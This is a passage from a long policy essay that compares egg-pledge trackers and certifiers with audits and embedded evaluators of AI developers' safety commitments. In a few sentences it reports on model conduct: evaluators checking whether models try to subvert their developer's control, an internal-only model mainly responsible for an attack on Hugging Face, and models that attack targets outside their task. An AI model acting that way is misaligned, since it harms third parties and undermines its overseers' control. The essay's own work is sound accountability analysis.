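The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) uses more specific labels than "Not Reporting". It labels Land O'Lakes, the American dairy company, "removed policy, not reporting, missed 2025 deadline" and Ruiz Foods "policy scope unclear". Such labels distinguish a company that has deleted its promise from one that has only stopped reporting on it.

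### How 92% became 68%

The Open Wing Alliance's results looked excellent until 2025. *New Data Shows 92% of Corporate Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*, the Alliance's release about its 2025 report, said companies had kept 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024. The rate had risen in almost every edition of the report, and in 2022 the Alliance had written that it expected companies to keep every pledge due by 2025 on time.

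Its report of 24 November 2026 was the first to include the 2025 deadlines. The Alliance counted over 1,700 fulfilled pledges, 250 on which companies were reporting progress, and 548 on which they were not reporting. That makes about 2,498 in all. If every one of them was due by 2025, then:

- companies have kept 1,700 / 2,498, or about 68%
- they have reported partial progress on 250 / 2,498, or about 10%
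- nobody can judge the other 548 / 2,498, or about 22%, from what the companies have published

The 68% is probably an upper bound on the share of due pledges that companies have shown they kept. Some companies finish early, so some of the 1,700 may have had deadlines after 2025. If 200 of them did, the rate for pledges due by then would be 1,500 / 2,298, or about 65%. In February 2026, Faunalytics took a figure of 64% from Chicken Watch that covered only deadlines of 2025 or earlier. Companies may also have finished in the nine months between the two counts, so the figures are compatible.

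Both rates combine pledges due in 2025 with older ones that companies had mostly met already. By February, companies had kept 93% of the 1,147 pledges that the Alliance counted as due by 2024, or about 1,067. The Alliance also said that more pledges were due in 2025 than in all earlier years combined, which suggests at least 1,150. An overall rate of 64% would then mean that companies had kept about 1,470 of 2,297 pledges, including only about 400 of those due in 2025. That is roughly a third of the 2025 pledges, and the same calculation with the November figures gives just under half. These are rough estimates, since the Alliance may not have counted in the same way each time.

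The counts in earlier editions are a reason for caution here. The 2022 report gives rates for two years, and Ethical Marketing News' *88% of Corporate Cage-Free Commitments Have Been Fulfilled* gives the number of pledges behind the second rate. The later counts come from the Open Wing Alliance (2023), its *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled*, and the 92% release. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

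| Edition | Deadlines up to | Number due | Fulfilled | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2020 | Not given | Not given | 85% |
| 2022 | 2021 | 982 | About 864 | 88% |
| 2023 | 2022 | About 1,300 | 1,157 | 89% |
| 2024 | 2023 | 1,342 | 1,199 | 89% |
| 2025 | 2024 | 1,147 | About 1,055 | 92% |

The number of pledges due fell by 195 between the last two editions, and the number fulfilled fell by about 144. The number due should not have fallen, because the later edition covered an extra year of deadlines and a pledge due by 2023 is also due by 2024. One likely explanation is that the Alliance changed what it counted. The 2025 release describes 1,147 as a number of food companies, and one company can make several pledges. McDonald's Korea, for instance, has its own entry. The Alliance may also have removed duplicates, companies that had closed, or pledges that companies had withdrawn.

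Removing withdrawn pledges would matter most, because it would raise the fulfillment rate even if no more hens were moved out of cages. If the Alliance had removed 40 unfulfilled pledges from its 2024 list, the rate would have risen from 89% to 92%. There's no sign that it did this, and the number of fulfilled pledges fell, which suggests some other cause. But anyone comparing editions needs to know whether the count still includes companies that delete their pledges.

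The Alliance also counted up to different months, April in 2024 and July in 2025, as a reader pointed out when Carley Betts announced the 2025 edition on the Effective Altruism Forum. Betts replied that the group had been busy with an investigation of egg farms, and that a count in April would also have shown a rise. The reader suggested counting only pledges kept by the end of the year in which they fell due. That would measure punctuality, which the 92% figure does not, because a company with a 2020 deadline could finish as late as July 2025 and still be counted. Sarfas, writing for The Humane League, nevertheless took the result to mean that the vast majority of companies with 2024 deadlines had finished on time.

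### Small companies, big companies and Asia

Another reader told Betts that the 92% would overstate progress if the companies that buy the most eggs kept fewer of their pledges. For example, 92 cafés might each use a million eggs a year, and 8 supermarket chains might each use 100 million. If the cafés have switched to cage-free eggs and the chains haven't started, companies have kept 92% of the pledges, but only 92 million of 892 million eggs, about 10%, are cage-free. If each chain is halfway there, about 55% of the eggs are cage-free, but the fulfilment rate is still 92%.

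Mercy For Animals reported in *Ten Years After Their Promises, Canada's Biggest Food Companies Are Still Failing* (2026), a release about a scorecard of 46 companies, that 15 had kept their cage-free pledges, including A&W Canada, Boston Pizza and Mary Brown's Chicken. Among the grocers, Costco was 22.6% cage-free in Canada, Sobeys had been at 17% for five years, and Walmart was at 9%. In the United States, Costco was at 85% and Walmart at 27%.

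Larger companies also look worse in the Business Benchmark on Farm Animal Welfare, which assessed 149 global food businesses. According to FarmingUK's *Global food giants lag behind on animal welfare commitments, report warns*, 69% of those that use eggs have pledged to end cages, but only 18% have finished. That means at most about a quarter of the companies with pledges have fulfilled them. Company size explains only part of the gap between this and the Alliance's 92%, because the Alliance left out pledges that were not yet due.

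Weighting each pledge by the number of eggs the company buys would answer the objection, but most companies publish only percentages. A tracker could use estimates for the biggest buyers and label them as estimates. This would add some guesswork to a simple count, but it seems worth doing for the few dozen companies whose purchases could change the total.

A count of pledges also doesn't show where companies have kept them. In the 2025 report, the fulfilment rate was 96% in Europe, 86% in Asia and 77% in North America. The Asian rate leaves out most multinationals' pledges because they had 2025 deadlines and the Alliance had not yet counted them, which explains the apparent conflict with Sinergia's finding. In the advocates' release on LiveNews.co.nz, Unilever reports 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, and 7% in Asia and Oceania for 2023. IHG counts nearly all of its hotels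 in the United States as aligned with its pledge, but none in Greater China. Both companies' worldwide pledges remain unfulfilled, and only regional figures show where. According to Sarfas, fifteen global companies published regional figures for the first time in 2024.

### Scoring the White House commitments

The AI study most like an egg tracker is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Seven companies accepted the commitments in July 2023, and sixteen had signed by the end of 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a phrase taken word for word from the text, such as "insider threat detection program". They scored each company one or zero on each indicator.

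A company earned a one only if its published documents showed it had done what the phrase describes. The researchers searched by hand, then used an AI search service to find documents they had missed. They accepted only what the company itself had disclosed by 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company controlled what it published. As a result, a news report that a company had broken its pledge could not lower its score.

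OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%. Anthropic got 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%, while Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13.3%. In the version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings, the abstract gives the average as 54% and the text gives 53.3%, but the scores listed in the text average 52.5%. Adobe's listed score of 36.7% is probably a misprint for 50%, because it is out of order in a list that otherwise runs from high to low, and a score of 50% would bring the average to 53.3%.

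The difference is bigger for the protection of model weights, where the abstract gives an average of 17% and the text 22.9%. Other details in the paper show that 17% is correct. This commitment has three indicators, so the sixteen companies could earn 48 marks between them. Eleven companies got zero, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had the highest score, two marks each. Amazon and Google must therefore have got one each, which makes the total 8 of 48, or 17%.

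The eleven companies that scored zero may still protect their models. A zero means that the researchers found no documentary evidence, or not enough. Companies take some web pages down and bury others several layers deep, and they have good reason not to publish details of their defences, which could help thieves. They had promised to publish information only under the commitment on public reporting, which accounts for 7 of the 30 indicators. On the other 23, a company could keep its promise in full, publish nothing and score zero.

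Some companies may have scored zero because the commitment hardly applies to them. Wang and colleagues note that some signatories largely do not develop models, so they have few weights to guard. These companies seem to have received no credit for protecting weights, whereas companies that make no audio or image models got full marks for watermarking. Partly for that reason, the watermarking average was 92.2%, compared with 83.9% among the eight companies that do make such models.

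A score of one can also be generous. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps that met what they considered a minimum standard of public accountability, even when the company's other actions undercut them. Meta got a one for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All sixteen companies got a one for joining an information-sharing forum, because all belonged to a consortium set up by the American government. Only seven got a one for a forum that shares information about risks.

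The commitments also had no baseline, so a company that already ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders who report flaws, would score a one without changing anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should publish a report six months after making such commitments, setting out what they did for each one and what they would not have done otherwise. It would be easy to check what a company did, but nobody can observe what it would have done without the commitments, which is also the problem with cage-free credits.

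### What silence is evidence of

The Alliance puts companies that don't report in a separate group, but its campaigners sometimes treat them as having failed to meet their pledges. In January 2026 the Open Wing Alliance (2026) named nine restaurant companies, including Krispy Kreme, Shake Shack and the Italian coffee company Illy, that had "not published fulfillment" of pledges due in 2025. It then said that these companies were still buying eggs from caged hens. A missing announcement doesn't establish that, though it may well be true of most of them. Sinergia later counted both Shake Shack and Illy as fully cage-free in Asia. Both groups could be right, because a company can finish in one region first or publish its result after January.

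How much silence tells us depends on how likely a company that had kept its promise would be to say so. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks, that the company kept its promise, and let d be the chance that a company that kept it would publish the fact. If companies that failed say nothing, the chance that a silent company kept its promise is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Take p as one half throughout. The values of d below are guesses, but the order seems right:

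- **Cage-free eggs.** A company that has paid for the change has every reason to advertise it, so d might be 0.9. A silent company then has about a 9% chance of having kept its pledge.
- **Bug bounties.** Outsiders can't claim a reward they haven't heard of, so d might be 0.95, and the chance is about 5%.
- **Programmes to catch insiders who steal.** A careful company may prefer not to describe one, so d might be 0.2, and the chance is about 44%.

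On these guesses, about 50 of the Alliance's 548 silent companies have kept their pledges, which would raise the overall rate from 68% to 70%. Treating silence as failure therefore makes little difference to the egg trackers' results. In the White House study, the assumption is reasonable for bug bounties, where Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that eight companies scored zero for third-party reporting, but we can infer very little from silence about the security of model weights. If we take companies' announcements at face value and assume nothing about silence, companies could have kept anywhere from 68% to 90% of egg pledges and from 17% to 100% of security promises.

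Companies are also more likely not to report their progress when a promise has many parts, like the five conditions of the Better Chicken Commitment. Faunalytics reports that by February 2026 companies had fulfilled 6% of the Better Chicken Commitment pledges due by 2025, and 76% of those companies had not publicly reported their progress. AI safety promises are more like the Better Chicken Commitment than like a cage-free pledge.

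A promise to publish something is different, because a company breaks it by publishing nothing. Tyler Johnston tracked the Seoul commitments in a February 2025 report card for The Midas Project, and part of his work was easy because he only had to look for each company's framework. But some cases were borderline. xAI published a document it called a draft and said it would finish a revised version within three months. Checkers could disagree about whether the draft counted as a framework, since the Seoul text didn't say whether a draft was enough.

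Johnston also graded the quality of the frameworks, which takes expertise and leaves more room for disagreement. A company can set its threshold for intolerable risk so loosely that no model would ever cross it, and to mark that company down, the grader has to decide what a good threshold would be.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, relies on such judgements throughout its AI Safety Index. The institute gathers public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts uses them to give letter grades in six areas, from risk assessment to plans for controlling very powerful systems. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers, got a D or a D−. The panel compares companies with what it thinks they ought to do, not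 with what they promised, so a developer could keep every pledge and still get a D because it had promised very little.

### Whether two graders would agree

The five scores differ in what they count and in how they treat a company that says nothing.

| Score | What goes into it | How silence counts | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Wing Alliance | Pledges past their deadline | As not fulfilled | Conduct, on the company's word |
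| EggTrack | Percentages from reporting companies | Left out | Conduct, on the company's word |
| White House study | 480 yes-or-no marks | As zero | Disclosure |
| Seoul tracker | One framework per signatory | As a breach | Disclosure, then the grader's judgement |
| AI Safety Index | Letter grades in six areas | As the panel sees fit | The graders' judgement |

Two people sorting egg pledges by the Alliance's rules would probably agree on nearly all of them, since the main task is checking whether a company has announced 100%. They would disagree mostly about scope, such as how to sort a company that has gone fully cage-free in Europe but pledged to do so worldwide. Even when they agreed, both would be wrong if the company's figure was false.

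For the AI commitments there is a direct measurement. Two of the researchers behind the White House study scored every company separately before comparing notes. They gave the same mark in 363 of 480 cases, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. But on a yes-or-no question, two people often agree by luck. If each had handed out ones at random at the study's average rate, they would have agreed about half the time:

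0.533² + 0.467² ≈ 0.50

Their agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) ≈ 0.51, which statisticians usually call moderate. The whole team settled the other 117 marks by discussion. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the wording of the commitments. Companies had promised, for example, to work on "advancing privacy", but the text does not say how much work is enough.

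Small differences in the rankings are not very reliable. In the White House study, each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the two scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company. OpenAI beat Anthropic by one indicator, 25 to 24, and another pair of scorers might easily have reversed the order. Anthropic came first in the AI Safety Index. The wider gaps are more believable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ranked highest under both methods, and in the White House study the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten signatories. Even that gap may partly reflect how much large developers publish, since the study scores companies on what they publish.

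## Outside audits of AI developers

Trackers can only sort what companies publish. Egg certifiers can check more because they send inspectors into barns. They also write the housing standard and can withdraw a farm's certificate. No organisation does all of this for AI developers, but several groups have worked out how one might. Anthropic and OpenAI have recently agreed to give a few outsiders access, and California and Illinois have passed laws on the subject.

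### Promising to meet a standard nobody has written

The former Humane League campaigner who replied to Jamie Harris in 2023 wanted AI developers to promise to run whatever tests a trusted body later approved, a promise modeled on the chicken-breed pledges. Harris asked whether evaluation groups such as Apollo Research could be that body. The campaigner said they were more like Cooks Venture, a company that bred slower-growing birds, because they develop the tests and someone else should judge those tests.

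He imagined a nonprofit or government committee with few conflicts of interest. It would approve tests written by evaluation groups, academics or even the developers themselves.

The chicken pledges show the strength of this idea, because advocates already had companies' signatures when University of Guelph researchers published their comparison of 16 strains of chicken in 2020. They also show its weakness, because a company that signed early couldn't know which birds it would have to buy or what they would cost. The price of slower-growing birds is probably one reason companies have kept so few of their Better Chicken Commitment pledges, which also depend on approved breeds.

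The campaigner thought food companies mostly give in when a campaign costs them more than the demand does, and a company can calculate the cost of cage-free eggs in advance. An AI developer would be committing to something much less certain, and he doubted that the cost of falling behind in AI had any upper limit. He later became less sure that this ruled out campaigns, because in a close race even a small disruption could hurt a developer.

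One way around the problem is for developers to promise to support an audit before they promise to act on its results. A developer can estimate what it would spend on staff time, computing and office space for an auditor, so it could commit to those before anyone had settled what the auditor would look for. The cost of holding back a model that fails is open-ended, and a company would want to see the test before promising to do that. The pledge also needs a fallback in case the committee never approves any tests. For instance, it could name the tests of Britain's AI Security Institute until the committee has its own.

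### Checking a developer against its own framework

An audit needs a written standard, and any developer with a safety framework already has one. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer check whether a company follows its framework. Twelve companies had published frameworks by May 2025, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had promised to commission such reviews.

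What an outside audit can establish depends on what the reviewer is allowed to see. Suppose a developer's safety framework contains the sentence "We will test every frontier model for help with biological weapons before we release it." With only published policies and an organisation chart, a reviewer can confirm that somebody has the job of testing. Internal reports would show that a test took place, and interviews might reveal that the testers had only two days to do it. Only technical records, such as logs from the servers that run the model, would show that the company tested the version it released, and did so before releasing it.

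Homewood and colleagues suggest that a reviewer turn the framework into a list of controls and check each one. For the sentence above, the controls might be a dated test plan, a results file that identifies the exact model, and a signature from a named executive before the release date. Homewood and colleagues combine their options into three packages.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
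|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A big accounting firm | An accounting firm and an evaluation group | An accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Published policies, organisation charts | Also internal reports and interviews | Also monitoring systems and code |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company has broken its framework | It delays nothing | It delays some steps until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some steps until it complies in key areas |
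| Timing | When the company likes | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Outsiders would learn less from the minimalist package than they do from an egg certificate. A company could truthfully announce that an accounting firm had reviewed it, even if the firm had found that the company skipped half its tests. Yearly reviews also leave long gaps, since a developer that releases a major model every two months would release six between reviews.

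A company has good reasons to agree to a review. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior managers, and rivals get some evidence that they are not the only ones taking precautions. But employees may hold back, and a review that wrongly finds no problems would give false reassurance.

Giving outside reviewers access also creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The evaluator METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key it used to access public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

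Even the comprehensive package would not settle whether developers had kept their vaguest promises, such as OpenAI's promise to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. A compliance review could confirm that the responsible committee met, read the evidence and judged the safeguards sufficient, but it would not establish whether that judgment was correct.

### How hard the auditor looked

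Two developers could both say truthfully that an outside auditor had examined them, though one had given the auditor ordinary access for a fortnight and the other had opened its code for years. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a way to tell such claims apart. It comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, set up. Brundage also worked on the compliance-review proposal. The scheme has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, and the first three work like this:

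| Level | Time | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | One system, through the API, in several versions and settings, plus a little private information about it |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the insides of key systems, samples of training and test logs, records of how the company allocates computing, internal documents and interviews |
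| AAL-3, high | Years | Full access to the insides of the models, more continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any area of concern |

The fourth level is for audits that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like AAL-1 work, because METR had API access to two versions of the model and some written answers about OpenAI's practices. An AAL-2 auditor would also see records of how the company allocates its computing, which would have helped confirm OpenAI's September training pause. But OpenAI would still supply the records, and an auditor who saw only samples could miss a computing job that someone had left out.

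The levels describe how thoroughly the auditor looked, not what the auditor found, so a developer could receive a damning report at AAL-3 and a favorable one at AAL-1. If companies began to advertise their level, customers might well mistake it for a safety grade, just as they can misread "UEP Certified" on eggs from caged hens. More access also doesn't fix a weak test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to make sure results reveal much beyond the settings in which researchers test a model.

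### Evaluators who work inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training and ask the people who built it about odd results, instead of testing a finished product from outside.

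The companies then negotiated the terms privately. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position had apparently softened. OpenAI told Reuters it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and Anthropic said the account did not match all of its discussions.

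Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in that tier while it reviews the weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

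OpenAI's version followed on 16 November, with the research groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of whether OpenAI's own alignment tests work well. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

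The terms differ a good deal, even between two groups at the same company.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see | Selected models, training data and flagged behaviour | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| What stays closed | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Free conversation with staff OpenAI has not approved | Whatever OpenAI declines to add on request |
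| What they can publish | Their findings, with narrow redactions that they can publicly question | Two reports, with redactions whose effect they can explain | A report on released models only |

OpenAI has agreed to give Transluce at least one internal-only model, but Transluce can't publish results about it. This restriction would matter most in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, for which an internal-only model was mainly responsible. If Transluce found a dangerous fault in such a model, its full report would reach the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public would not learn of the fault from Transluce.

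Apollo faces a different difficulty, because it can't freely publish what OpenAI staff tell it. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, if an engineer mentions that the team skipped a test, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so a careful reader would know that information was missing but not what it was.

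Critics think OpenAI has fallen well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. This reply is reasonable for a first pilot, but Altman had promised more than a pilot.

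A more basic gap is that, as thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo and METR will look for misbehaving models, Transluce will look for weak tests, and Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers. This work is useful, possibly more useful than a compliance review.

Embedded evaluators are also limited by time. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had more material than anyone could read, including everything that 1,200 agents wrote to one another, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Egg inspections are quicker, since an inspector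 can see a barn in a morning.

Developers also get time to act before the public learns of findings. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use. Waiting protects nothing when the finding is that the company ignored its own rules, so a good agreement would treat the two cases differently.

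METR's November report on Anthropic is an example of what deep access can produce. Under an arrangement that began before the embedding programme, METR had internal data and interviews with researchers. It concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. The public therefore learned something important that only Anthropic could have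 known before, but has to trust METR for part of the reasoning.

### What the law and the accord require

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, the signatories agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The word "or" leaves them a wide choice, because an auditor would normally check a company against a standard, while an evaluator might study one question about one model. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro. On a generous reading they may satisfy the clause, although none of them is an audit in the sense used for egg farms.

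California has passed two laws that come closer to the campaigner's idea. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on the same day. The first, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency, according to a California State Senate release. Independent Verification Organizations will assess AI systems and models, and will have to show that they have the expertise. Gizmodo reports that the law also creates a commission to write voluntary safety standards. If so, one public body would write the standards and the verifiers would apply them, much as the campaigner wanted, though developers can decline to take part.

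The second law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A 2025 analysis for the California Legislature defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires an independent third party to carry out. If the final text kept that definition, the register would not cover voluntary reviews under SB 813 or the evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI. It would become useful once California made some audits compulsory.

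Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. That leaves a little over a year to find enough qualified auditors and agree on what they should check. The work on assurance levels might help define how thorough an audit must be, because a law that required only "an audit" could be satisfied by two weeks of testing a model through an API.

### Who pays the auditor

Egg producers pay their certifiers, and an auditor who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, in western India, where the state required certain polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

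*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with a state environmental regulator. The researchers put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under a new audit system. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

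Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. In response, plants cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

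The researchers changed several things together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Repeat checks are powerful even when they are rare. If engineers repeat one reading in five and an auditor falsifies ten, the chance that they catch at least one is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Much of this would also work for egg farms, which are numerous and have common checklists. A certification scheme could assign auditors at random, pay them from pooled fees, and send a second auditor to a sample of barns. It could also publish the distribution of audit scores without naming any farm. A farm needs 90% to pass under UEP Certified. If many farms scored 90 or 91 and almost none scored 88 or 89, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that auditors were rounding up. The Gujarat readings showed a similar pattern.

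Very little of the Gujarat audit system would carry over to AI developers in the same form. There are only a handful of frontier developers and perhaps as few groups able to audit them, so assigning auditors at random would not change much. Reuters says the companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at once, which would make the pool even smaller. Repeat checks are also harder. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney, but when OpenAI and the AI Security Institute tested the same two models, they disagreed about which was more likely to attack targets outside its task. The Gujarat plants probably cleaned up because they answered to a regulator that could act on an honest report, and the White House accord has no such regulator.

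The common fund would be the easiest part to transfer. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their spending on training, and a body they did not control could hire the evaluators. Arrangements currently vary. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the company they assess, a standard Accenture appears not to meet.

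Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and a place to work. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't depend on developers' fees. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an unpaid evaluator still needs the developer's permission to return. Transluce plans a fuller assessment at OpenAI in early 2027 and has yet to settle the details with the company, so its staff will be writing up their first findings at about the time they negotiate access for the second round. There is no sign that this will soften the report, and Transluce has promised to publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. But in Gujarat the trouble came from auditors who wanted to be invited back, and the need for access can influence an evaluator in the same way as a fee.

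### Keeping a poor framework

Even if an honest auditor with full access confirmed that a developer had followed its safety framework to the letter, the framework might still be a bad one. Homewood and colleagues accept this and distinguish a compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are enough to control the risks.

Compliance reviews could even make frameworks worse. A developer that meets all five controls in its framework gets a cleaner report than one that fails four of 40. A company that expects to publish its results every year has a reason to promise less, and developers can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like.

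The reply to this objection is that the two kinds of review need different people. Anyone can read a published framework and judge whether it is strict enough, as Tyler Johnston and the AI Safety Index panel already do, but outsiders can't see whether the company follows it. Even the best framework is of little use without a compliance review. Publishing the number and content of the controls next to the result would also make it somewhat harder for a company to look good by listing only a few. This reply seems right, but it depends on outside critics having some influence over what goes into the framework, and at the moment they mostly don't.

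Outsiders with access to unpublished material have also begun to judge whether a company's reasoning is good enough. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February risk report, drawing on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This was in effect an adequacy review, but it relied on METR's expertise because there is still no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough. A certifier of the kind the campaigner wanted would have to set that standard.

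METR's November findings have led to a dispute over one of Anthropic's thresholds. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the report with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and wrote that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stands under the policy.

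## What happens when a pledge is broken or withdrawn

Inspectors and trackers can establish that a company has broken its pledge, but in both industries the company has often lost very little as a result.

### When it pays to keep a pledge

The former Humane League campaigner's rule is that a company signs a pledge when it expects resisting the campaign to hurt it at least as much as doing what the campaigners ask. He thought this explained most of the variation between companies, though he called it an oversimplification and based it on experience rather than statistics. Some of the effects are hard to estimate. For example, a company that signs gets good publicity but may also worry that activists will see it as an easy target.

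His rule concerns signing, but keeping a pledge involves much the same sum as the one for a seller tempted to pass off caged eggs as cage-free. With C as the cost of keeping the pledge, q as the chance that someone proves a breach and L as the loss that follows, a company that cares only about money keeps its pledge when

C < q × L

or, put another way, when q is greater than C/L. All the figures below are invented.

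| Promise | Cost of keeping it (C) | Loss if a breach is proved (L) | Chance of proof needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel group buys only cage-free eggs | $1.5 million a year | $4 million | 38% |
| An AI developer pays a security firm to try to steal its weights every year | $20 million a year | $300 million | 7% |
| An AI developer holds back a dangerous model for three months | $2 billion | $300 million | No chance is high enough |

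The hotel group uses 30 million eggs a year, and cage-free eggs cost five cents more each, or $1.5 million a year in total. If outsiders have a 20% chance of proving a breach, the group expects to lose $0.8 million by cheating, which is less than it saves, so it cheats. If an auditor raises the chance to 90%, the expected loss is $3.6 million and the group buys the cage-free eggs.

Better checking makes no such difference to the developer in the last row. Precise wording, inspections and public records all raise q, but q can't go above 100%, and even a certain loss of $300 million is much less than the $2 billion cost of keeping the promise. Where C is larger than L, checking alone can't make a promise worth keeping, though a developer might keep it anyway because its leaders believe in it or its staff would leave if it didn't.

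C and L can also change after a company signs. In 2015 and 2016, a bird flu outbreak made ordinary eggs almost as expensive as cage-free eggs, and many shoppers switched. Grocers therefore saw cage-free sales jump just as campaigners were asking for pledges. Shoppers went back to ordinary eggs when they became cheap again, according to Šimčikas's essay *Will companies meet their animal welfare commitments?*, which uses figures up to 2019. Šimčikas also warned that if many companies broke their pledges in the same year, as they did in 2025, each would get less bad publicity.

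### Food companies that gave up

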